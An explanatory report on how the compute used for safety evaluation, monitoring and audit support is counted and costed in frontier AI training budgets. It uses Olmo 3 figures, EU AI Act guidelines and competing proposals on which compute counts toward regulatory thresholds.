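# Counting the Cost of Safety Evaluation and Monitoring in Frontier AI Training Budgets

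## Training budgets and the safety work inside them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most are large language models, which are networks of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that learn from text and other data to produce text, computer code and actions. Developers train them on clusters of thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and this computing power, or compute, is one of their largest expenses. They use some of it for safety work, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities, monitoring training runs for bad behaviour, and running models for outside auditors. Estimates of what this work costs can differ by a factor of ten or more even when people agree on the facts, because they count in different units and divide by different totals.

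### How developers build a model

Work on a model starts with experiments, in which researchers train many small models to compare data, designs and settings before they commit a cluster to a long run. Pretraining comes next and is normally the largest single run. The training program feeds the model trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and after each batch adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token a little better. In fine-tuning, the model learns from a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions, or pairs of a better and a worse answer. In reinforcement learning, the model generates complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, a grader scores them, and the program makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. After release, the developer runs the finished model for customers. Running a model without changing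 it is usually called inference.

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, went through all of these stages, and the institute has published what each one cost. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) point out in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that model developers almost never do this. The models come in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, both small by frontier standards. Each size has a "Think" variant that reasons at length before answering and an "Instruct" variant that answers directly.

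Safety work uses the same chips as training. To run an evaluation, the developer gives tasks to a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at one moment in training) and grades the results. Monitoring runs continuously alongside training or use. A second model may read the rollouts as they appear, or a small classifier may check the model's internal activity. Audit support means giving outside testers a working copy of the model, chips to run it on and staff to help. Most of this work is inference, in which a model generates or reads tokens without any change to its parameters.

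### Four units of account

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, such as a multiplication or an addition. Laws and research papers usually state training compute as a total number of FLOP, which is 10²⁴ or more for large models. FLOP per second measures speed. A GPU-hour is one chip reserved for one hour, whether it is computing or idle. The cost in dollars is the number of GPU-hours times the hourly price, which is roughly $2 for the H100, the Nvidia chip used to train Olmo 3. Calendar time is the number of days that pass before the next step can begin.

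*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses calendar time as its main measure of cost. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the 32-billion-parameter Think model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Calendar time shows costs that are easy to miss in other units. One round of fine-tuning took 36 hours of parallel training runs, then about 12 hours to evaluate the results, merge them and confirm a checkpoint, so about a quarter of the two days went to work other than training.

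### Two estimates of training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the EU's AI Act applies to large models, set out two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other starts from the hardware:

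C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the average utilisation, or the share of that peak speed the work achieves.

The 6 in the first formula comes from counting operations per token. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the pass takes about 2P operations. Inference uses only this forward pass, whether the model is reading a token of the prompt or generating a new one. Training adds a backward pass to work out how the parameters should change. Each parameter then takes part in two more multiply-and-add steps, one to calculate how the error depends on that parameter and one to carry the error back to the preceding layer. These steps add about 4P operations, bringing the total to about 6P per training token, three times as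 many as inference.

The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters at a time, so for them P has to be the number of parameters in use. The formula also omits most of the computation for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. This computation is no longer negligible for long texts.

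The two methods give different estimates for Olmo 3. The 32-billion-parameter model was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, so 6PD gives 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²), or about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ettinger and colleagues report about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024, or about 977,000 GPU-hours, at roughly 41% utilisation. With the H100's peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second, the hardware formula gives 1.43 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 35% more.

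Most of that gap comes from an easy mistake with U. The 41% describes the run at full speed, when each GPU processed 1,960 tokens per second. At that rate, 5.5 trillion tokens would have taken 779,000 GPU-hours. The remaining 198,000 went to crashes, restarts and slower running, and the formula needs an average that includes them. Using only the full-speed hours lowers the hardware estimate to 1.14 × 10²⁴. Attention computation probably accounts for the remaining gap of about 8%. The European Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, so if 1.14 × 10²⁴ is close to the truth, even the estimate that applies 41% to all the GPU-hours would qualify.

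### The same test in different units

Suppose the developer tests the 32-billion-parameter model with five million rollouts, a hypothetical number, of 10,000 tokens each, about the average length in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. Generating these 50 billion tokens at 2 FLOP per parameter per token takes 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.3% of the FLOP in pretraining.

Converting that figure into GPU-hours requires a utilisation rate, which is low for inference. A model can read a long prompt all at once, but it generates one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for each one, leaving much of its arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, assume 15 to 35% utilisation for pretraining and fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, which consists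 largely of generation, they give 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. At 5%, the test takes about 18,000 GPU-hours, or 1.8% of the pretraining hours, which is six times its share measured in FLOP. At $2 an hour, it costs $36,000. At 1% utilisation, it would take 90,000 GPU-hours.

The low end is plausible. In the final reinforcement learning of the 32-billion Think model, Morrison and colleagues recorded 68,500 GPU-hours for generating rollouts, while the training side processed about 18.7 billion tokens. If the generating chips produced only those tokens, they ran at about 0.5% of peak. Any discarded rollouts would raise that figure, but it would take a very large number of them to reach 5%. The training chips were also underused, spending about three quarters of the time waiting for rollouts.

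Calendar time depends on how the developer schedules the job. The test would take about 18 hours on all 1,024 GPUs and nearly 12 days on 64 of them. Training may have to stop while the test runs.

### The choice of denominator

An overhead is the extra cost of an activity divided by the cost of the work it accompanies. That work can be defined in several ways. The narrowest definition is the final run, the training that produced the released model. R&D compute also includes experiments, failed runs and unreleased models. The company's total compute also includes inference for customers.

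Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million GPU-hours on the cluster that trained Olmo 3. Final runs took 1.49 million, and the other 6.85 million, or 82.2%, went to development: searches for good settings, failed runs, and comparisons of data mixtures. Development took 68.5% of the hours in pretraining, where the final run is huge, and more than 91% in every later stage. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had put development at about half, for a pipeline that consisted mostly of pretraining.

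The total excludes 4.87 million GPU-hours used to generate training data on another supercomputer, whose AMD chips are not comparable hour for hour with the chips counted in the total. It also doesn't list evaluation separately, so any hours spent testing Olmo 3 are either included in the stage totals or missing.

Frontier companies publish no such tables, but Denain and Wu derived a rough equivalent from the finances of three of them. They compared each company's spending on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind its released models. Final runs made up 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. These shares are notably close, given that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and the other two spent $216 million and $141 million.

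Each of those percentages is uncertain. OpenAI's total rests on press reports of $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed two years and counted $2 billion for research. Assuming one year instead would raise the share of final runs to about 12%, and assuming three would lower it to 8%. At MiniMax, a single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the estimated cost of final runs, and its cost could be anywhere between $5 million and $51 million. Z.ai disclosed only the computing it bought from others, so its true share is probably below 12.3%. Still, no plausible correction would make final runs the larger part.

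Olmo 3's 17.8% for final runs falls inside this range, and Morrison and colleagues treat the match as corroboration. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because they measured GPU-hours for one model family, while the company figures are in dollars and cover everything, including basic research. Measuring in FLOP would narrow the gap between development and final runs, because experiments use chips less efficiently and so perform fewer operations per hour. If Olmo 3's experiments ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, final runs would account for 30% of the FLOP. Morrison and colleagues cite the same inefficiency but argue that it would make the gap even wider.

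The widest total includes OpenAI's inference for customers, which Epoch AI estimates at $1.8 billion for 2024, bringing the company's compute spending to $6.8 billion. The table compares these totals with the cost of the 18,000 GPU-hours of testing from the example and with $10 million of evaluation at OpenAI. Both the GPU-hours and the $10 million are hypothetical figures.

| Evaluation bill | Denominator | Size of denominator | Bill divided by denominator |
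|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 GPU-hours | Olmo 3, final reinforcement learning runs | 115,000 GPU-hours | 16% |
| 18,000 GPU-hours | Olmo 3, all final runs | 1.49 million GPU-hours | 1.2% |
| 18,000 GPU-hours | Olmo 3, final runs and development | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 0.2% |
| $10 million | OpenAI 2024, final runs | about $480 million | 2.1% |
| $10 million | OpenAI 2024, R&D compute | about $5 billion | 0.2% |
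| $10 million | OpenAI 2024, all compute | about $6.8 billion | 0.15% |

None of these percentages is wrong, but some compare safety spending with a more suitable budget than others do. The cost of testing checkpoints of the released model is best compared with the cost of the final training run, research into new evaluation methods with R&D spending, and checks on customers' conversations with inference spending. A percentage becomes misleading when the numerator covers a whole company's safety work and the denominator covers one training run, or the reverse.

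An overhead also differs slightly from a share, because a share is measured against a total that includes the safety work itself. The two are practically equal at 1%, but an overhead of 25% is a share of only 20%.

### What the account is for

Deciding whether a model crosses a legal threshold requires a FLOP total and a rule about which operations to include. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Whether evaluation belongs in that total is a legal question, but it hardly matters for a test like the one in the example, because the test's 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP are about a thousandth of the error that the European Commission tolerates at the threshold. If the model had ten times the parameters, the test would use about a hundredth of that error. GPU-hours, dollars and money lost while chips sit idle don't directly affect the answer.

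A manager planning a budget needs figures in GPU-hours, money and days, with an allowance for failed jobs, because idle chips cost as much to rent as busy ones. Denain and Wu convert FLOP to money by dividing by the chip's peak speed times its utilisation, converting the resulting seconds to hours, and multiplying by a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. The same number of FLOP therefore costs seven times as much at 5% utilisation as at 35%. A manager who allots evaluation 0.3% of the training bill because it uses 0.3% of the FLOP will run out of chips early. The relevant total for planning is the capacity available in the weeks when the tests have to run, which may be a small part of the cluster for a test late in reinforcement learning.

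Safety's share of publicly reported totals is also hard to compare across companies and years, because the totals change. Anthropic's expense for compute and infrastructure rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Safety spending that stayed constant in dollars would have fallen to about a quarter of its former share, even if no tests were cut. The split between R&D and inference changes too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows OpenAI's compute divided about evenly between the two in 2025, whereas R&D took clearly more the year before. Safety work that used a constant share of R&D compute would therefore have used a smaller share of total compute.

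The term "training compute" can mislead general readers because it can mean the compute used for the final run or for a model's whole development, and an overhead could be a percentage of either. Epoch AI meant the final run alone when it explained why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, and it added that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total once experiments are counted. Morrison and colleagues ask developers to publish, at minimum, the ratio of total development cost to the cost of the final run. For Olmo 3 this ratio is 5.6, so a 1.2% overhead on final runs is equivalent to 0.2% of the total.

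## What the law and proposed standards count as training compute

Safety tests, monitors and failed experiments run on the same chips as training, but rules differ on whether their operations count towards a model's training compute. The most detailed official rule is in the annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Developers use this rule to work out whether a model exceeds the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

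A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the EU authorities within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Since August 2026 the EU has been able to fine developers that don't comply. The AI Office, which supervises these developers, sent them its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

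### The EU rule

The guidelines build on recital 111 of the AI Act. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law that courts use to interpret its articles. Under recital 111, cumulative training compute includes activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The guidelines turn this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly contributes to changes in its parameters.

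The recital's wording concerns what the developer intended, while the guidelines' wording concerns what the compute contributed to. From the recital alone, a developer could argue that refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, doesn't count as training compute because it isn't intended to make the model more capable. That argument fails under the guidelines because refusal training changes the model's parameters.

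Developers may leave out several kinds of compute:

- "purely diagnostic processes", such as evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses)
- experiments that help only through the lessons people learn from them
- the training of teacher models for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score rollouts in reinforcement learning
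- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- the recalculation of intermediate results to save memory

Developers "need not" include these items, so a cautious developer can still count its tests. Two developers with identical models and tests could therefore report different totals and both comply.

The exemption for evaluations matters only for the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. This narrower definition applies, for example, to the 10²³ FLOP threshold above which a model that can generate language normally counts as general-purpose. Evaluations don't update parameters, so they are excluded without a special exemption.

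Synthetic data gets stricter treatment. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. It can leave out this compute only if the samples are publicly accessible, or if the whole experiment fails and it discards all the results.

In the hypothetical test of Olmo 3, whether the compute for generating rollouts counts depends on how the developer uses them. Generating the five million rollouts takes 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. If they serve only as a test, the developer can exclude all of this compute. If it generates the same rollouts as private training data and keeps the best tenth, it has to count all 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, plus about 10²¹ FLOP for training on the rollouts it kept.

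The word "purely" makes it unclear whether some tests are exempt. The Olmo 3 team evaluated the results of its parallel fine-tuning runs before merging them and confirming a checkpoint. The guidelines exempt evaluations by name, but tests like these contribute something to the model's capabilities, even though none of their output goes into the training data. A test whose transcripts later become training data is a clearer case, because it is no longer purely diagnostic.

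The guidelines are not binding law. They set out how the European Commission will enforce the AI Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The list of exemptions may also change as technology develops, though it doesn't seem to have changed so far. The main amendment of 2026, the Digital Omnibus regulation, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and changed several others, but the summary in the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions no change to the 10²⁵ threshold or the method of counting. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to 2026, apparently by mistake, since the official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated 18 July 2025.

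### Other proposals

The EU's science service, the Joint Research Centre, asked outside experts how to define cumulative compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend an "inclusionary-by-default" approach, in which every technique counts unless a rule exempts it. In practice their default is narrower than it sounds, because it covers only computation that contributes directly to the parameters of the released model. For unclear cases they give two questions:

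1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for training that depend on the model's current state?

If the answer to either question is yes, the developer counts the computation. Their annex doesn't mention evaluations, but it exempts computation whose outputs never feed into a parameter update, so an ordinary evaluation doesn't count.

The second question covers reinforcement learning rollouts, which the model generates for its own training. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and training on that move took about 10¹¹. A definition that counted only the training step would exclude more than 99% of the computation.

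They disagree with the EU guidelines on synthetic data. They would exclude the compute used to generate data that other developers could reuse, partly so that the rule treats companies that generate such data the same as companies that buy it. They acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count, and the guidelines follow the recital.

Under their approach, a developer could also certify that all the techniques it hasn't tracked add up to less than 20% of training compute, and then wouldn't have to itemise them unless the regulator asked. The 20% figure comes from the gap between hardware-based and parameter-based estimates of training compute, which differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models. Taking the geometric mean of the two, as the study's main text recommends, leaves a difference of about 18%, which Erben and colleagues round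 up to 20%. The annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, but for Olmo 3 the two means differ by only about 1%. A test that used 0.3% of pretraining FLOP would be far too small to need tracking under this rule, even if it weren't exempt.

The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of leading AI developers, had already proposed an industry standard in its 2024 *Issue Brief*. The standard would exclude discarded versions and branches of a model, since they don't feed directly into the final one. It would also exclude recalculation done to save memory. Training uses the intermediate results of the forward pass again in the backward pass, but storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete some and calculate them a second time. This extra work doesn't affect what the model learns.

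The brief doesn't mention evaluations, but it does cover safety filters, which are separate models that check what a chat model reads or writes. Unless a developer trained the filter and chat model together, each has its own compute total, even if customers always use them as one system. The Frontier Model Forum would also accept any approximations that together change the total by less than 5%.

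Some researchers favour a much broader rule. They would count everything that goes into developing a model except work whose sole purpose is to reduce risks to society. Experiments, failed runs and ordinary benchmarks would count. A test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon would be exempt, as long as the developer used it for nothing else.

American laws go into less detail. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also required a compute cost above $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law.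 Neither definition mentions evaluation, red-teaming or monitoring. California's list consists of work that changes the model, so refusal training counts but, on the most natural reading, testing does not. It is less clear whether synthetic data and discarded rollouts count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which also defined frontier models by compute but was vetoed by the governor.

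### The same activities under four rules

The table applies the four more detailed rules to six activities. "Probably" means that the rule doesn't mention the activity, so the answer is based on the rule's general principles.

| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Count everything except pure risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmarks | Exempt | Exempt | Not covered | Count |
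| Dangerous-capability tests | Exempt | Exempt | Not covered | Exempt if they have no other use |
| Refusal training | Count | Count | Probably count | Exempt if it has no other purpose |
| Reward models | Training exempt; scoring rollouts probably counts | Training usually exempt; scoring rollouts counts | Probably separate models | Count |
| Monitors that only raise alarms | Probably exempt | Probably exempt | Probably separate models | Exempt if they have no other use |
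| Failed runs | Exempt if nothing carries over | Exempt | Exempt | Count |

Reward models are hard to classify because the developer uses compute both to train the reward model and to run it on every rollout to score it. The EU guidelines explicitly exempt the training but don't mention the scoring, which probably counts because it contributes directly to parameter updates. Erben and colleagues make the same distinction for models that stay fixed while they guide training, but they would count the training of both the main model and the auxiliary model if the two improve each other during training.

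Whether a monitor's compute counts as training compute can depend on how the developer uses the monitor. A monitor that reads rollouts and alerts staff to bad behaviour is a diagnostic tool. If the developer then lowers the reward for any rollout it flags, it works as a reward model, and running it contributes to the trained model's parameters.

For most developers, the row on failed runs matters far more than the rows on testing. Counting everything would multiply the total for Olmo 3's final runs by 5.6 in GPU-hours, or by about 3.3 in FLOP if the experiments ran at half the utilisation of the final runs. At that FLOP ratio, a developer with the same mix of work would reach 10²⁵ FLOP with final runs of only 3 × 10²⁴. Counting the hypothetical test would add 0.3%. If regulators adopted the broad rule without raising the threshold, they would cover many more models.

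### Penalising careful developers or inviting relabelling

The main argument for exempting safety tests is that counting them would discourage testing. A developer just below a threshold could cross it by testing more, and would then face duties that a less careful competitor avoided. This would mainly deter voluntary testing, because developers above the threshold have to evaluate their models anyway.

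For a test like the one in the example, the penalty would be very small. The test would matter only if the developer were within 0.3% of the threshold, and the developer could offset it by training on 0.3% fewer tokens. The argument is stronger for safety work that uses more compute. If tests and monitoring together added 10% to training FLOP, a developer that wanted to stay under the threshold would have to cut its training by about 9% or do less safety work. Continuous monitoring could plausibly add that much, since a monitor may have to read every rollout.

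The argument against an exemption is that developers could relabel ordinary work as safety testing. This would be easiest in reinforcement learning, where a training rollout and a test rollout can use the same model, task and grader. Relabeling was less of a concern when the EU drafted the AI Act. Pretraining, which is hard to pass off as a test, then accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Later stages have since taken up a larger share. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025, used about 20% of its compute after pretraining.

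If reinforcement learning uses 20% of a model's training compute, a developer could hide roughly 5 to 11% of the total by passing off all its rollouts as tests. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it. Generation therefore makes up a quarter of the FLOP in reinforcement learning if the developer trains once on every rollout, and 57% if it discards three rollouts out of four. The hidden compute is many times what the genuine test in the example would add, so the incentive to relabel rollouts could be stronger than the disincentive to test.

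Under the EU rule, calling these rollouts tests would simply be false, because they feed into parameter updates. The difficulty is in detecting it.

Supporters of the count-everything rule say it addresses both worries. Everything counts at first, so developers can't exclude work just by relabeling it. They have to show that the work serves only to reduce risks to society, and work with mixed purposes counts in full. Careful developers still get an exemption for their safety tests.

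The word "only" is the exemption's weak point. A test of whether a model can break into computer systems also measures how well it programs, and the product team will want to see the results. Refusal training reduces harm, but it also makes the model easier to sell to businesses. A strict reading of the exemption would cover very little safety work and penalize careful developers again, while a loose reading would again make it easy to relabel other work as safety work. Regulators would also have to judge a developer's motives, which are hard to establish from the outside.

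Erben and colleagues warn against exempting training techniques on the grounds that they are meant for safety. They argue that safety and capability are often hard to separate, and that safety techniques can make a model more capable. One of their case studies gives some support for this. Tülu 405B, another model from the Allen Institute for AI, went through preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Developers use the same method to teach refusals. The tuning raised the model's average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2, so it wasn't purely a safety measure, although different answer pairs might have had another effect.

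The same case suggests that exempting refusal training would make little difference. The preference tuning took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while training the original model took 4 × 10²⁵, or 80,000 times as much. Even if refusal training took a hundred times as much compute as the preference tuning did, counting it would add only about 0.1% to the total.

A rule based on where a computation's output goes is probably easier to enforce than one based on its purpose. Training systems can record which rollouts entered a parameter update, and an outside checker could compare those records with an itemised compute report, but no comparable record exists for motives. An output rule does miss test results that influence training without entering a parameter update, such as when a developer uses them to choose between checkpoints or decide what data to collect next. However, the compute involved is usually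 small compared with training, and the EU guidelines already exempt experiments that contribute only through what people learn from them.

### Taking tests out of a hardware-based estimate

A developer that wants to leave out its evaluations also has to separate their compute from its total. The parameter-based formula, 6PD, already excludes them because D includes only training tokens. The hardware formula counts everything the chips did during the measured period, so it includes evaluations run on the training cluster in that time but not the same evaluations run on another cluster.

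The size of the error depends on how the developer measures utilisation. If it averages the operations the chips actually performed over all the hours, including the test, then the test adds its true 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. But developers often measure utilisation when training is at full speed (41% for Olmo 3) and apply that figure to every GPU-hour. The estimate then counts the 18,000 GPU-hours of testing at 41% utilisation, although the chips ran at 5%. The test appears to have used 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, about eight times the true figure, and the error would be larger if the chips had run at 1%.

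| How the test enters the estimate | FLOP added | Share of Olmo 3's pretraining (1.14 × 10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations actually performed | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 0.3% |
| 18,000 GPU-hours at 41% utilisation | 2.6 × 10²² | 2.3% |
| 90,000 GPU-hours at 41% utilisation | 1.3 × 10²³ | 12% |

In the last two cases, the developer should subtract the test's GPU-hours before multiplying. If it calculates the full total and then subtracts the test's true 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, almost 90% of the error remains in the 18,000-hour case, and a larger share remains in the 90,000-hour case.

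Removing a test's hours is easy when it ran on its own chips, because the cluster's job log records how many it used and for how long. It is much harder when a monitor shares a chip with training because, as Erben and colleagues point out, utilisation figures don't separate programs that run on one chip at the same time. Developers could move the exempt work to separate chips, but sending data between the two groups would slow the work down. Erben and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to exempt specific techniques. They also prefer the hardware method for regulation, because it is simple and reveals little about a model's design. That preference is hard to reconcile with the exemptions in their own annex, although a discarded run is at least a separate job with its own entry in the log.

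By contrast, the parameter-based formula leaves out generation that developers should count. In the final reinforcement learning of Olmo 3's 32-billion Think model, training on 18.7 billion tokens took about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6PD formula. The formula omits the additional 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP used to generate those tokens, and the compute used for any rollouts the team discarded. A developer using this method has to add 2P FLOP for each generated token that counts.

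Recalculation to save memory can require a bigger correction than testing does. If the program repeats the entire forward pass, it performs 8P operations per token instead of 6P, a third more. Both the EU guidelines and the Frontier Model Forum exclude these extra operations. A developer that measures utilisation with the chips' activity counters will include them unless it corrects the figure.

The European Commission allows an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate, and all the errors in the table fit within that margin. If a developer's only error were applying training utilisation to its test hours, it would stay within the margin until the tests took about 43% as many GPU-hours as training. This threshold is above 30% because including the tests also raises the reported figure. In practice, other errors use up part of the margin. Applying 41% utilisation to 90,000 hours of testing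 and all of Olmo 3's pretraining hours, including those lost to crashes and slower running, gives 1.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About 27% of that figure is error, which is just within the 30% margin.

The margin exists because training compute is hard to estimate precisely, especially before training has finished. Developers must still use their best judgement and document their assumptions, so it would be hard to justify including test hours that they can already identify from the job log. Even a small error can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. If a model's true training compute is 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and test hours inflate the estimate by 2.3%, the reported total is just over 10²⁵, and the developer would notify the EU about a model that is below the threshold.

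## What one safety evaluation costs

Developers pay for a test whether or not regulators count it as training compute. Running the model on the test's tasks takes about

C = T · A · L · 2P

Running a safety evaluation takes about 2PTAL FLOP, where P is the number of parameters in use, T the number of tasks, A the number of attempts at each task and L the number of tokens per attempt. The factor of 2P is there because a model performs about 2P operations for each token it reads or writes.

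The formula leaves out four costs. A person or a second model has to grade the answers. Many tasks need a software environment, such as a simulated company network for the model to attack, and some need GPUs of their own. Evaluators also do elicitation, drawing out abilities that a model doesn't show by default, for example by fine-tuning a copy until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Finally, staff have to build the tasks, restart failed runs and read transcripts.

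### A suite of 10,000 tasks

A hypothetical model has 10¹¹ active parameters and is trained on 10¹³ tokens. Training takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6PD formula. The developer tests the model on 10,000 tasks, with 10 attempts at each and 20,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 2 billion tokens. At 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, the test takes 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 0.007% of the training compute.

The test's share of GPU-hours is eight times its share of FLOP, because training runs at 40% utilisation and the test at 5%. On H100 chips, training takes about 4.2 million GPU-hours and the test about 2,250, or 0.05% of the training figure. At $2 per GPU-hour, training costs $8.4 million and the test $4,500.

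Outside testers usually pay the model's owner per token instead, which can cost much more than the chip time. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. It reports 21,730 rollouts with 9 models on 9 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, for about $40,000. That is roughly $1.84 per rollout or, with 2.5 billion tokens in the logs, $16 per million tokens. At that token price, the example suite would cost $32,000, seven times the estimate for chip time. The comparison is rough because token prices vary widely between models and HAL covers ordinary skills, such as coding and web browsing, rather than dangerous ones.

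Costs vary widely around HAL's average. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) reports that the cost per task ranged from $0.08 to $32 on a set of real software bugs. *VeriContest* (2026) describes a programming benchmark that cost $7.81 to run with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $987 with GPT-5.5. Token prices explain only part of such gaps. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) compares six agents that tied near the top of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Their median token use per run differed by a factor of 7.3, and among the four with comparable prices, the agent that cost least per run used the model with the highest price per token. L therefore depends on the task, the model and the model's scaffold (the software that gives it tools and runs it step by step). A developer that uses an old model's token counts to budget for a new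 model can be badly wrong.

### Longer attempts in dangerous-capability tests

A limit of 20,000 tokens per attempt is enough for a question or a short task, but tests of hacking ability now allow thousands of times as many. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models. The model could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on each of 71 tasks that required breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and up to 100 million on a simulated 32-step network attack. The institute made five attempts at each task.

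Lower token limits would have missed some of what the models can do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, found that the models could solve about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the limit doubled, so each further gain of that size required twice as many tokens as the one before.

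A low token limit reduces performance most on the hardest tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete hacking tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time. Raising the limit to 50 million increased that length to about 14 hours.

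Raising the token limit improves scores much more on some tests than on others. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising it from 1 million to 10 million improved scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. Evaluators have to try several limits to find out how much more tokens improve scores on a given test.

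The table applies the formula to the example model with different suites, assuming that every attempt uses all its tokens.

| Suite | Tokens | FLOP | Share of training FLOP | GPU-hours | Share of training GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tasks, 10 attempts, 20,000 tokens | 2 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10²⁰ | 0.007% | 2,250 | 0.05% |
| Same suite, 80 attempts per task | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 0.05% | 18,000 | 0.4% |
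| 71 tasks, 5 attempts, 50 million tokens | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ | 3.6 × 10²¹ | 0.06% | 20,000 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 tasks, 10 attempts, 50 million tokens | 5 × 10¹² | 10²⁴ | 17% | 5.6 million | 133% |

The 71 long tasks take almost nine times as much compute as the 10,000 short ones. Giving all 10,000 tasks the long limit would take more GPU-hours than training the model.

The figures for long attempts are upper bounds, because many attempts end early and token logs for agents often count the same text many times. The scaffold sends the model the whole history again at every step. An agent that adds 500 tokens at each of 100 steps produces a history of 50,000 tokens, but a log that counts every resending shows about 2.5 million. The chips can store their intermediate results for the earlier text and avoid repeating most of that work. For an estimate of FLOP, L should therefore count only the tokens the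 chips process, here about a fiftieth of the logged total.

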